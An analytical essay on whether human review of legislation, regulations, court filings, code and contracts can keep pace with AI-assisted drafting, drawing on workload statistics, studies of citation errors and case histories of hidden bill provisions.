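Requests to the office rose 72% in the first 60 days of the Congress that began in January 2025, to 5,623 from 3,271 in the same period of the previous Congress, according to Burke's April 2025 testimony, *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*. Over the first 13 months, the rise was 5.7%, to 23,239 from 21,979, according to the March 2026 testimony. Reports about the office often cite the 72% figure, and Gizmodo's *It’s Absolutely Terrifying* presents it as the growth for 2025 compared with two years earlier.

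Excluding the first 60 days, the 13-month total is 17,616 requests, 6% fewer than the 18,708 in the previous Congress. So the early surge mostly reflects requests that came sooner. If AI had been producing many additional requests, the later months should also have had more requests than before, because staff had better tools by then.

The number of attorneys has also grown faster than the number of requests. The office had 68 attorneys in 2024 and 78 in the first session of the current Congress. Dividing each 13-month total by these numbers gives about 323 requests per attorney in the previous Congress and 298 in the current one, a fall of 8%. The real fall is probably larger, because the office had fewer than 68 attorneys when the previous Congress began.

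Requests per attorney have fallen, so the load on each attorney can have risen only if the average request takes longer. An 8.5% increase in the average time would offset the fall, and that would happen if about one request in 12 took twice as long as before. Nobody can say whether this has happened without knowing how many requests arrive as AI text and how long those take.

Capacity has also grown less than headcount. The attorneys' average experience fell from 15.5 years in 2018 to 12.1 in April 2025, and 58% of them now have less than ten years of service. Burke describes a "training bottleneck" because the experts in an area of law must also train the newcomers to it, so hiring at first reduces the time available for review. Four of the office's 11 hires in one year were returning attorneys, which eased the problem.

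Much of the pressure predates chatbots. House members introduced 49% more bills in the 2021–22 Congress (9,709) than in the 2015–16 Congress (6,536), and ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of the 2021–22 Congress. The number rose another 9% in the next Congress. The office also prepares almost three bills for every one that members introduce, so much of its work never becomes public.

The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* gave Congress another reason to ask more of its drafters. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so bills may need to spell out more. Burke told House appropriators that this adds to the workload, according to Roll Call's *Congressional agencies look for boost amid government downsizing* (2025). In *FY2027 Appropriations Priorities*, Stockwell (2026) asked for more money for the office on behalf of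 the advocacy group BPC Action. She based the request on growing demand for the office's work and *Loper Bright*, and didn't mention AI in making it.

#### A track without legal review

The office already has a way to limit delay by reducing scrutiny. In 2025 Burke announced its first "formatting only" track, which lets clients who bring their own text have it formatted without any legal review. He presented this as sensible triage, since not every client wants a full review and the attorneys can concentrate on those who do.

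AI makes the track riskier, though nothing in his testimony suggests that the track was a response to AI. Someone who couldn't have written forty pages of statutory language before can now produce them in minutes and have an expert office format them. The bill may then look as if an attorney had read it.

Burke also planned a "floater team" of two or three attorneys who would move each week to whichever subject had the worst backlog. When an office divides its work by area of law, the health finance team can be overwhelmed while another team has time to spare. Attorneys who move between teams shorten the waits without reading any bill less carefully, provided they know enough about each subject.

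#### Unequal access to AI

The people who send drafts to the office have more freedom to use AI than the attorneys who check them. Charlotte Lee, who helped design software for the office, told Politico that members and interest groups may write with AI, while the attorneys can't use commercially available AI. However, the House has authorised some of the office's staff to evaluate Microsoft Copilot, and the office has an in-house tool that shows how a bill would change existing law.

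The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and about half are in use, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. One Republican aide uses Copilot to write amendments to spending bills. A group of House conservatives has built an AI tool to generate legislation that complies with the Senate's rules for budget bills, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026).

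House guidance forbids staff to use AI to finalise legislation. Most staff members interviewed for the Inquirer's article didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case where someone had been disciplined. In one public lapse, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna filed a summary of a defence bill amendment that still contained a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". Luna said her staff had used AI for the summary but that she hadn't used it for the amendment.

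Politico found no entirely AI-written bill that had reached a vote in either chamber. The reported harm so far is extra work for the office, and the evidence for it is accounts from people familiar with the office.

### A software company that doubled its output

Software developers have much better records of what happens when drafting gets easier. A developer who wants to change a program submits a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it into the main code. The system logs who wrote and reviewed each change and how long each step took.

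*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output with AI within a year. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. AI use accounted for only part of this increase. By comparing each developer with others in the same month, the paper estimates that AI use raised output by a factor of 1.46.

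The company had more developers by the end, so total changes rose more than output per person, to 3.1 times the baseline. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times the baseline, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
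| Changes merged | 91% | 85% |

Given the growth in volume, these percentages mean that the number of changes that received a written comment rose by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but the number she approved without comment doubled. The number of changes that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

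Delays also increased. Before the surge, 90% of the merged changes that received a commented review were finished within about 63 hours of the first work on them. That rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 in 2026. Across all merged changes, delays shrank in 2026 because more changes bypassed careful human review. The company measured success by the number of merged changes, which didn't reflect the longer waits for reviewed changes or the thinner scrutiny overall.

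AI-written changes also took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code. These increases are modest and fall far short of showing that checking AI work takes longer than doing it.

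He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The merge rate fell by only six percentage points, and reverts, which undo earlier changes, made up a slightly smaller share of the total. After adjusting for how busy developers were, the researchers found that those who had merged an AI-written change were no more likely to follow it with a repair than with a new feature. But these measures miss faults that surface later and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company may also have labelled safer changes as AI-written.

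One enthusiastic company that put no limit on AI spending may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a wider sample of public AI projects from 224 organisations. Reviewers looked at about 80% of the changes that had no detectable AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors probably account for much of it. In another open-source sample, *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most changes made by a person and an AI tool together closed without any explicit review. Thinner review is clearly not limited to one company, but how much of it AI causes is less certain.

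#### What carries over to law

The evidence about reviewers applies most directly to law. As drafts multiplied, the typical reviewer did no more careful reviews than before, and the extra drafts went through with a quick approval, an AI check or no human check at all. An agency legal office or a legislative drafting office has a similarly limited supply of expert hours, and often less room to expand it. The company could ask more of its developers to review each other's work, while the House office needs years to train an attorney.

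The reassuring results on quality transfer much less well to legislation. Software developers can run automated tests on a change before merging it, monitor it afterwards and undo it the same day, but legislators have no such tests. If a statute mistakenly leaves Washington, DC, out of a programme, nobody may notice until someone applies for money, and correcting the mistake usually takes another act of Congress. A low rate of repeals would therefore be very weak evidence that reviewers had missed nothing.

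The drafters' incentives also differ. The company's developers had to keep working with the code they merged, so they had a reason to submit changes that worked. A lobbyist who sends an AI-written amendment to a committee may benefit from a fault that the committee misses. The software data don't show how often hurried reviewers would catch a deliberate fault.

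## Checking sources and legality

A hurried reviewer misses different problems depending on which checks she skips. The legal checks on a brief or a draft rule come in a sequence, and each takes more work than the last.

| Check | What the checker does | How she knows she has finished |
|---|---|---|
| The cited authority exists | Looks up each citation | Every citation leads to a real case or statute |
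| The draft quotes it correctly | Searches the source for the quoted words and confirms the page | Every quotation matches |
| It supports the point | Reads the relevant part of the source | She has read enough of each source to judge |
| The text is consistent with one named precedent | Reads the precedent and compares the draft with it | She has reached a view on that case |
| The text is consistent with all relevant law | Finds every statute, regulation and decision that might matter, then compares each one | Nothing in the draft tells her |

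### Looking up what a draft cites

A US case citation shows where to find a decision. For example, "995 F.2d 348" means page 348 of volume 995 in the second series of the Federal Reporter, which publishes appeals court decisions. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes an AI-written document that gave this citation for a case called *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*. The citation belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, so anyone who looks it up sees the mistake at once.

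Exposing an invented case can take longer than confirming a real one, because a failed search doesn't prove that the case doesn't exist. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the nonprofit Free Law Project that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database, CourtListener. But CourtListener returned nothing for 132 genuine citations in the test set that Liu and colleagues built. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of these as errors, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25%.

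Checking a quotation mostly means searching the opinion for the words. Page references are harder to check because the official page numbers come from commercial publishers' editions. About a fifth of the opinions that AI systems retrieved in the same tests had no usable text or no page numbers.

Somebody has to read a case to find out whether it supports the point it's cited for. One lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a Pennsylvania decision, for a rule about what a defamation plaintiff must prove, but the decision doesn't discuss that question. Misrepresented cases can outnumber fabricated ones. In the researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about AI-invented material, the entry for a UK immigration case from November 2025 lists one fabricated case and four real ones that a lawyer misrepresented.

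AI systems can already do much of this checking, though they raise many false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appellate briefs, added some AI-written case summaries, and gave several models legal search tools. GPT-5 found 95% of the altered quotations, 83% of the misrepresented cases and 53% of the wrong page references, but only 41% of the passages it flagged contained a planted or known error. For Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model running in different software, that share was 76%, but it found only 63% of the errors, compared with 84% for GPT-5. About a quarter of the citations in the full dataset were wrong. A carefully written brief would have far fewer wrong citations, so an even larger share of the flags would be false.

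### One precedent or all of them

The last two checks in the table are the pair Ascher contrasts in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*. Under his test, an agency may use a model's output only if verifying it takes clearly less effort than doing the analysis. Otherwise, he calls verification impracticable.

Suppose a lawyer would need 40 hours to find out whether a rule fits existing law, with 25 hours spent searching for cases and 15 reading the 30 she finds. If a model gives her a memo on 30 cases, concluding that none conflicts with the rule, she can check its account of those cases in 15 hours. But to confirm that it missed no conflicting case, she has to do the 25-hour search herself, which brings the total back to 40 hours. The memo therefore passes Ascher's test as a summary of the 30 cases but fails it as proof that the rule is lawful.

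If the memo had cited one particular case as conflicting with the rule, she could have read that case in half an hour and decided whether it did. A model can therefore be useful for challenging a rule's legality well before an agency can rely on it to certify that the rule is lawful. Ascher lists playing devil's advocate among the things language models might do well.

His test also assumes that the model's output replaces the lawyer's own analysis. If she does her 40 hours of research anyway and the model's output includes a relevant case that she missed, the output was worth having. Verifying the whole memo would still have taken as much work as the analysis, but she didn't need to do that.

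### Errors that leave no trace in the text

In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's court rules on AI, Williams (2026) explains why the most demanding checks take so much more work than the others. A checker can find errors of commission, such as a misquotation or a misstated holding, by comparing the filing with the record. Williams argues that the only way to find an error of omission is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do. He cites a New York judge who named "jurisdictional slippage" as a major problem in AI-generated filings, meaning that they ignore the state appeals court decisions that control the case.

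Williams concludes that reviewing the output can't catch omissions "even in principle". That is right for a checker who has only the document, but other people may already have done the search she needs. For example, a brief may rely on a decision that another court has since overturned, and neither the brief nor the decision will show this. But legal publishers have for decades maintained citators, indexes showing how later courts treated each case, so a lawyer with a subscription can look it up. Hicks reports that the Free Law Project is building a free citator, with more than 80 volunteer legal experts helping to create the test set. Opposing counsel also has a reason to search for the missing precedent, and the judge can read it once counsel names it.

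A checker can't look up every omission in an index. Hicks describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments from earlier filings or conceded points that the client didn't need to give up. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice these mistakes.

Courts already accept statistical evidence about omissions when parties exchange documents before a trial. Each side may have to hand over its relevant documents and can use software to find them. Lawyers label a sample by hand to measure what share of the relevant documents the software found. Williams points out that this works because the set of documents is fixed and people can label a sample at reasonable cost. He doubts that anything similar works for generated legal arguments, since each one is unique.

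A lawyer can still roughly estimate how many relevant cases have been missed. Suppose a model's memo cites 20 relevant cases, and her own short search finds 10, eight of which are in the memo. The model seems to find about 80% of relevant cases, so there should be about 25 in all (20 ÷ 0.8). Together, she and the model have found 22, which leaves about three that neither has seen. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

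The method assumes that the two searches are independent, and they rarely are. Both tend to turn up the famous cases, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of missing cases too low. She also can't learn from it whether one of the three decides the matter. But it takes far less work than a full search, and a high estimate is a good reason to reject the memo. Ascher proposes putting the same question to the model more than once, which takes even less work. If the answers differ, the lawyer knows that something is uncertain. She learns less if they agree, because two runs of one model can make the same mistake.

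### Error rates of legal research tools

The most often quoted error rate for commercial legal research tools is 17% to 33% of answers, which includes unsupported answers as well as incorrect ones. It comes from a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites against the claim that such tools don't hallucinate. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a legal database and then have a language model write an answer from what they find. The American Bar Association already cited the study in a 2024 ethics opinion, so the tests are at least two years old, and the products have changed since.

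Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) report more recent figures for their own research system in *GANDR*. They asked 185 legal questions and supplied passages from a fixed collection. An answer counted as correct only if it reached the right conclusion and every citation pointed to a supplied passage. The system failed on 20% of the questions with GPT-5.4 as its underlying model and on 29% with a smaller open model. Given the questions and passages without the system, the smaller model failed on 62%.

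The 20% shouldn't be read as a small improvement on the older range, because the questions differ. The law was also much easier to find than in real research, because the collection had been built from the benchmark's own materials. However, some answers failed only because their citations were in the wrong format. The citation test checked only that the cited passage existed, and a second AI process checked whether each source supported the claim. Measured against the judgements of two people with legal training, this process caught 88% of the poorly supported claims, and 80% of the claims it flagged were poorly supported.

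To measure how often models invent citations, Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were false for the early GPT-3.5 models. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024 but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These figures exclude real cases that the models cited for the wrong point.

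If each of 30 citations in a document independently has a 1.23% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.9877³⁰, or about 31%. If the chance for each is 6.57%, it is about 87%. False citations probably cluster in some documents, which would lower both figures. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to verify.

Williams argues that a lawyer needs to know how often a tool makes errors, how serious they are, and how likely she is to notice them. The studies he reviews measure only how often errors occur, for particular tools at one point in time, so a lawyer who wants to focus her checking where the tool is weakest has little evidence to guide her.

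### Why people still skip the easiest check

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database held 2,334 cases in November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks. The database counts cases in which a court decision dealt with the invented material, so it misses fabrications that nobody caught.

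The problem may have begun to shrink. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline, and he doesn't consider the total large. Liu and colleagues argued in June that the problem wasn't correcting itself, but the later figures count against that claim.

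Late counting could also explain part of the decline. At the end of 2025 the database listed an estimated 712 decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Subtracting the 1,390 cases from 2026 from the current total leaves 944 from earlier years, so Charlotin has apparently added more than 200 older decisions since then, an increase of about a third. If the third-quarter figure also grew by a third, it would exceed the current first-quarter figure.

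Governments have skipped the same check. South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy on 25 March 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April. ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reports that the news outlet News24 then found that several academic journals the draft cited were fictitious. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced the draft's withdrawal on 26 April after an internal inquiry confirmed the problem, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026).

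Malatsi said somebody had probably included AI-generated citations without verifying them, according to CNA's *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*. The draft had passed through a department and the Cabinet, and apparently nobody in either looked up the references. Reporters took about two weeks to find the problem. Replacing the draft will take much longer. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reports that Malatsi has promised a new one by March 2027.

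A federal judge in Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order with similar faults in a case over state restrictions on teaching about diversity, equity and inclusion. The order cited an appeals court decision that doesn't exist, named the wrong parties, quoted invented legislative text and attributed declarations to fictitious people. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports the court's explanation that a law clerk had used a generative AI tool and that the draft should never have been filed. The court called the errors "clerical". In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, threw out the resulting preliminary injunction and reassigned the case to another judge.

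Reminding users to check AI output doesn't reliably get them to do it. The journalist Joanna Goodman describes an English insolvency case in which a junior lawyer at the firm Pinsent Masons submitted inaccurate AI-generated material. The judge obtained the chat transcript, which contained repeated reminders to check citations against authoritative sources. When the judge queried one citation, the lawyer replied with an AI-generated explanation that was also inaccurate. The lawyers responsible for the case didn't know that their colleague had used AI.

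In all these cases the check would have taken little effort, but each person who handled the text could assume that somebody else had done it. Better models may make skipping the check more tempting. At an error rate of 1.23%, a lawyer would on average look up about 80 citations before finding a false one, and by then checking may feel pointless.

### Who pays, and whether sanctions work

Suppose looking up a citation takes five minutes. A lawyer who files a brief with 30 unchecked citations saves two and a half hours. Opposing counsel, the judge's clerk and the judge may then each have to check them, which could take up to seven and a half hours in total. Liu and colleagues cite court decisions in which judges complain about this transfer of work, and filings in which lawyers gave lack of time as their excuse for not checking.

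For people without lawyers, though, even the easiest check can be expensive. Commercial legal databases may charge up to $100 for a query, the US federal courts' system charges by the page, and the free databases have gaps. In Canada, the nonprofit CanLII publishes the decisions of all the country's courts for free, so one tribunal could reasonably say that confirming a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

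US courts have responded mostly with penalties. In 2023 a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The case became famous, yet Bloomberg Government reports that about 90% of the 712 decisions on record at the end of 2025 came from that year. A federal court in Indiana said that lesser sanctions were "insufficient to deter the conduct".

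This doesn't show that sanctions have no effect, because AI use was growing at the same time and false citations might have risen faster without penalties. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which a detector flagged about 1% of the text as AI-generated in 2023 and about 18% in 2026. The apparent fall in 2026 doesn't show that sanctions work either, because Charlotin attributes it mainly to better tools. Comparing similar courts with heavier and lighter penalties would be a better test.

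Written policies don't always ensure that people check AI output. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 decision from Mississippi, a lawyer filed invented material even though the law firm's policy required independent verification of AI output. Williams observes that the policy didn't specify how much checking the tool and the task required. The court ordered the lawyer to take training courses on AI.

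Penalties also work best against the errors that are easiest to prove. A model rule that New York judges may adopt makes signers responsible for ensuring that a filing contains no fabricated cases or statutes. Another state's new rule, which UNC Law Library quotes, requires filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited", but a lawyer can meet that requirement and still miss the precedent that decides the case.

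### How courts review an agency's reasons

When someone sues over a US federal regulation, the court looks for a rational connection between the evidence, the agency's reasoning and its decision. Jones and Ünel explain in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* that the agency must therefore support the rule with evidence, consider alternatives, answer significant comments (roughly, those raising a point that could change the rule) and give coherent reasons. A rule is unlawful if the agency ignored key evidence or gave inconsistent reasons, whether or not AI helped to write it.

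One standard ground for striking down a rule is that the agency failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. The phrase comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court case. The Transportation Department had repealed a requirement that new cars have either airbags or automatic seat belts, because it had come to doubt the seat belts would do much good. The Court held the repeal unlawful, in part because the department hadn't considered requiring airbags alone.

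That was an error of omission, but the judges didn't have to search all possible alternatives to find it, because the people challenging a rule do the searching and can work from the comments submitted on it. If a company warned that a rule would shut down a certain kind of plant, the court can look for an answer in the agency's explanation. If there is none, the court can confirm that as easily as it can confirm that a citation is false.

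The list depends on who comments, though. Jones and Ünel write that industry and interest groups use the process mainly to preserve arguments for a later lawsuit. If a group can't afford to comment or sue, its objection may be missing from the record, and no court will look for it.

### When reasons become cheap

An agency's stated reasons for a rule used to be evidence that it had thought about the rule, because a careless agency would have found it hard to write a convincing explanation. If a model can write one in minutes, the explanation should be weaker evidence of that thought.

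Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, quantifies the loss. In an invented example, half of all rules result from careful deliberation. Before AI, 90% of the careful rules and 30% of the careless ones came with a convincing explanation. A reader convinced by an explanation could therefore put the probability of careful deliberation at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If AI raises those shares to 95% and 90%, the probability drops to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%, barely above the 50% the reader would have assumed without an explanation.

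Ascher warns that language models will probably produce weak but plausible arguments when instructed to, even if the instruction is only implied. Jones and Ünel add that an official who asks a model to justify a safety standard it has proposed may have no way to confirm that the justification reflects how the model arrived at the standard.

Courts can test an agency's explanation against the record instead of treating it as a sign of deliberation, and a fluent but careless explanation can fail that test. A challenger can check whether a cited study supports the agency's cost estimate, or whether the agency answered a comment it claims to have answered. Jones and Ünel therefore doubt that the law will do much to restrict agencies' use of AI, provided that the final rule weighs the evidence and explains the decision. They also point out that the reasons agencies give were never a pure record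 of their thinking. Agencies often settle a rule before they invite comments, write the final explanation to survive a lawsuit, and hire contractors to read and summarise what the public sends.

In the example, suppose challengers test each rule against its record, and 90% of the careful rules and 30% of the careless ones survive. A surviving rule is then 75% likely to be careful, even if every explanation reads equally well. The reply to the worry that reasons are easy to produce is therefore sound as long as careful rules keep surviving the test more often than careless ones.

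AI could weaken that too. If an agency uses one model to summarise the comments and another to answer the summary, every comment may get a relevant-looking reply although no official has considered any of them. A reply that misstates the comment would reveal this, but an accurate and superficial one might not. Jones and Ünel suggest that an agency may be on firmer ground if a model proposes three standards with their advantages and disadvantages and the agency picks one, than if it adopts a single proposal without further explanation. But an agency can use a model to add two weak alternatives to the one it already prefers with little effort, and a judge who reviews only the final text may not be able to tell.

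A judge is also unlikely to ask how the agency used AI unless something outside the rule raises suspicion. Most readers of a rule don't have a challenger's brief showing where the explanation and the record disagree.

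## Finding hidden provisions in bills and contracts

Someone looking for a hidden provision has no list of citations to look up, and before a vote she seldom has an opponent's brief to guide her. She doesn't even know whether there is anything to find. A provision can escape her in three ways:

- It sits deep in a long text, on a page that she skims or never reaches.
- It works through a cross-reference or a definition, so she has to open another law, or turn back forty pages, to see its effect.
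- It comes from two or more clauses that are harmless apart. In the invented bill discussed earlier, the minister could escape the spending limit only by combining an emergency power with a power to modify the Act.

### Counting the combinations

Length alone hides a provision fairly poorly, because a text twice as long takes only about twice as long to read. The number of possible combinations of clauses grows much faster. A bill of 200 clauses contains 19,900 pairs (200 × 199 ÷ 2) and 1,313,400 sets of three (200 × 199 × 198 ÷ 6). At one minute each, a reader would need more than eight working weeks to check the pairs and more than ten years to check the sets of three. The drafter needs only one combination that works and already knows which one it is.

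Reviewers don't compare every pair of clauses in a bill, because most clauses have nothing to do with each other. Two clauses usually interact only if one refers to the other, they share a defined term, or one overrides everything else. A bill with 200 clauses has 19,900 pairs. If each clause refers to three others, at most 600 pairs are linked by a reference. If five clauses also apply "notwithstanding any other provision of this Act", each of them could affect all the rest, which adds at most 985 pairs. The reviewer then has fewer than 1,600 pairs to consider, about 8% of the total, and ordinary software can list them. She will still miss interactions that the wording doesn't show, such as two clauses that draw on one fund under different names, and many that involve older laws.

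A bill also has more than one reader, and only one needs to spot a hidden clause to expose it. If 100 people read the bill and each independently has a 3% chance of spotting the clause, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. In practice, readers tend to skip the same dull pages, which lowers that chance. A reader who spots the clause must also reach somebody who can remove it before the vote. In two US cases, a clause became law even though readers had spotted it in time.

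### A missing time limit in the PATRIOT Act

The United States has 93 chief federal prosecutors, called US attorneys, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. Under a 1986 law, the attorney general could fill a vacancy for 120 days. If the Senate hadn't confirmed a permanent US attorney by then, the district court could appoint an interim one to serve until the Senate did. In March 2006 a law reauthorising the USA PATRIOT Act, an antiterrorism statute, removed both the time limit and the court's role. The House Judiciary Committee's *House Report 110-58* (2007) explains that this created a possible loophole allowing interim appointees to serve indefinitely without Senate confirmation.

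The new wording mentioned neither courts nor the 120 days. It let an interim appointee serve until a presidential appointee qualified for the post, which sounds like a limit. A reader had to compare the new wording with the old statute to see what had changed. The negotiators explained the section in one sentence, saying that it "addresses an inconsistency in the appointment process of United States Attorneys".

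Somebody not named in the committee's account had added the clause, without debate, to the conference report, the compromise text that House and Senate negotiators send back to both chambers for a final vote. Marshall (2007) traced the clause to Senator Arlen Specter in *So who dropped that*, a post on the news site Talking Points Memo. Specter appeared to have acted at the Justice Department's request. A speaker in a House debate that May also attributed the clause to the department's top political appointees (Congressional Record, 2007).

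At least one office understood the change before it passed. Senator Patrick Leahy told the Senate in February 2007 that he had objected through his staff, "but to no avail" (Congressional Record, 2007). The clause had been in effect for nine months when the Justice Department told at least seven US attorneys to resign on 7 December 2006, and only after that did it become a public controversy. In internal emails that then became public, Kyle Sampson, the attorney general's chief of staff, wrote of the new power, "if we don't ever exercise it then what's the point of having it?" He proposed using it to install a former Republican Party researcher in Arkansas without the usual deference to the state's senators.

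On 26 March 2007, the House voted to restore the 120-day limit, and the repeal became law on 14 June, according to the archived summary *Interim Appointment of U.S. Attorneys*. The loophole had lasted 15 months. The old limit had gaps too. The Congressional Research Service found that attorneys general had sometimes made several interim appointments in a row, including four for one person. Republicans on the committee also noted that a president could dismiss a court's appointee and let the attorney general start a new 120-day term. Courts were still hearing disputes about the 2007 wording 18 years later, according to Roll Call's *High profile cases to test wording of US attorney law from 2007* (2025).

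### A right to sue for eight senators

In November 2025 Congress was trying to end a 43-day government shutdown. The funding package included a 64-page bill to pay for Congress itself. Section 213, headed "Requiring Senate notification for disclosure of Senate data", took up most of the bill's last 13 pages. In the text that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2025) published, the section amends a 2005 law by renumbering its paragraphs, inserting definitions and replacing one subsection. These changes let senators sue the government for at least $500,000 per "instance" if investigators had obtained their data without notifying them.

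How much a senator could claim depended on the definition of "instance", which covered each account or record collected, each secrecy order and each search. If investigators had taken records from two accounts under one secrecy order, a senator could count three instances and claim $1.5 million. The section applied to instances since 1 January 2022. It didn't mention Jack Smith, the special counsel who had investigated Donald Trump's efforts to overturn the 2020 election, or the eight Republican senators whose phone records the FBI had obtained in 2023. A reader had to know about that investigation to see who would benefit.

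The published text is time-stamped 11:25 a.m. on Sunday 9 November, and the Senate voted to advance the package that night, but people still found the clause quickly. Dan Sullivan of Alaska, one of the eight senators, discovered it when he and his staff read the bill, according to CBS News' *Most GOP senators whose phone records were searched won't seek damages*. Reporters described it while the package was still pending. Bloomberg Government's *Shutdown Deal Would Let Senators Sue Over Jack Smith Searches* cited two people familiar with the process who said that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, had led the effort behind the clause.

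Accounts differ on who else knew. Representative Austin Scott told the House that the Senate leaders of both parties had known about the language, but a person familiar with the Judiciary Committee's Democrats told Bloomberg Government that those Democrats were surprised. House Speaker Mike Johnson learned of it only after the Senate had passed the bill, according to NOTUS's *House Jams Senate With Measure Stripping Senators’ Abilities to Sue*.

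The House could still have removed the clause. Scott and another Republican, Chip Roy, objected to it in the Rules Committee, which decides what amendments the House may vote on. A Democrat quoted in the Congressional Record's *Repeal of Senate Notification Requirements Relating to Legal Process* (2025) said the committee's Republicans refused to allow a vote on removing it. Any change would have sent the package back to the Senate and prolonged the shutdown. Scott said members had to choose between opening the government and keeping it closed, and almost all House Republicans voted for the package.

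A week later, on 19 November, the House voted 426–0 to repeal the clause, according to States Newsroom's *US House votes to cancel big payouts* (2025). Thune accepted the criticism of the process but defended the clause itself, and he didn't bring the repeal to a vote. In January 2026 the House used the Senate's own method, voting 427–0 to attach the repeal to spending bills that Congress had to pass by the end of the month to avert another partial shutdown, as Bloomberg Government's *House to Jam Senate by Repealing Power to Sue Over Probe* (2026) reports. President Trump signed the package on 3 February, according to *Corruption, not Accountability* (2026), a press release from Rep. John Rose's office.

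A competent reader needed minutes or hours to recognise what either clause did, probably less time than it took to write. The readers who objected could not remove the clause without holding up a bill their colleagues wanted. More reading time would not have changed that, but a rule limiting each bill to one subject might have.

These two cases can't show how often hidden provisions escape notice, because a clause that nobody has noticed can't appear in any collection of examples. Both cases became famous after somebody exposed them, and the 2006 clause might have stayed obscure for longer if the Justice Department hadn't dismissed so many prosecutors at once.

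### The "retail glitch" in the 2017 tax act

Careless drafting can produce the same kind of surprise even when nobody is hiding anything. The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 let businesses immediately deduct the full cost of many investments if the tax code gave the asset a life of 20 years or less. The act also merged several categories of interior building work into one, "qualified improvement property". Congress meant to give this category a 15-year life, but the final text left it off the list of 15-year property. Shop and restaurant refits therefore fell under the general 39-year rule for commercial buildings.

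A shop that spent $390,000 on a refit could deduct only about $10,000 a year instead of the whole sum at once. A reader could see this only by combining the new category, the list of asset lives and the rule on immediate deductions, none of which looked wrong by itself. The accidental omission lasted more than two years, much longer than the senators' right to sue, before Congress corrected it retroactively in the CARES Act of March 2020.

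### Contracts that people sign unread

Most people who accept standard terms never open them. A 2014 study by Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen of visits to 90 software companies' websites found that only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 looked at the licence agreement, and most of those read very little of it. Economists had suggested that a few careful readers could protect everybody else, because a seller with bad terms would lose those readers' business. This protection is probably weak when so few people read the terms.

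Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network whose terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. The clause was blatant and confined to one section, but 98% of the students missed it.

Negotiated business contracts get more attention because each side pays a lawyer to read them. If one side quietly alters an agreed draft, anyone who kept the earlier version can use comparison software to find every changed word in seconds. A first draft is harder to check because there is no earlier version to compare it with. Goodman quotes a LinkedIn post by David Howorth, a director at the contract software company Avvoka, who wrote that the review problem now building up is real, plausible clauses that are wrong for the job at hand. She also reports that Alex Smith, of the software company iManage, thinks opponents will tend to catch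 invented cases in court, while mistakes in a contract stay hidden until something goes wrong.

### Planting flaws for AI to find

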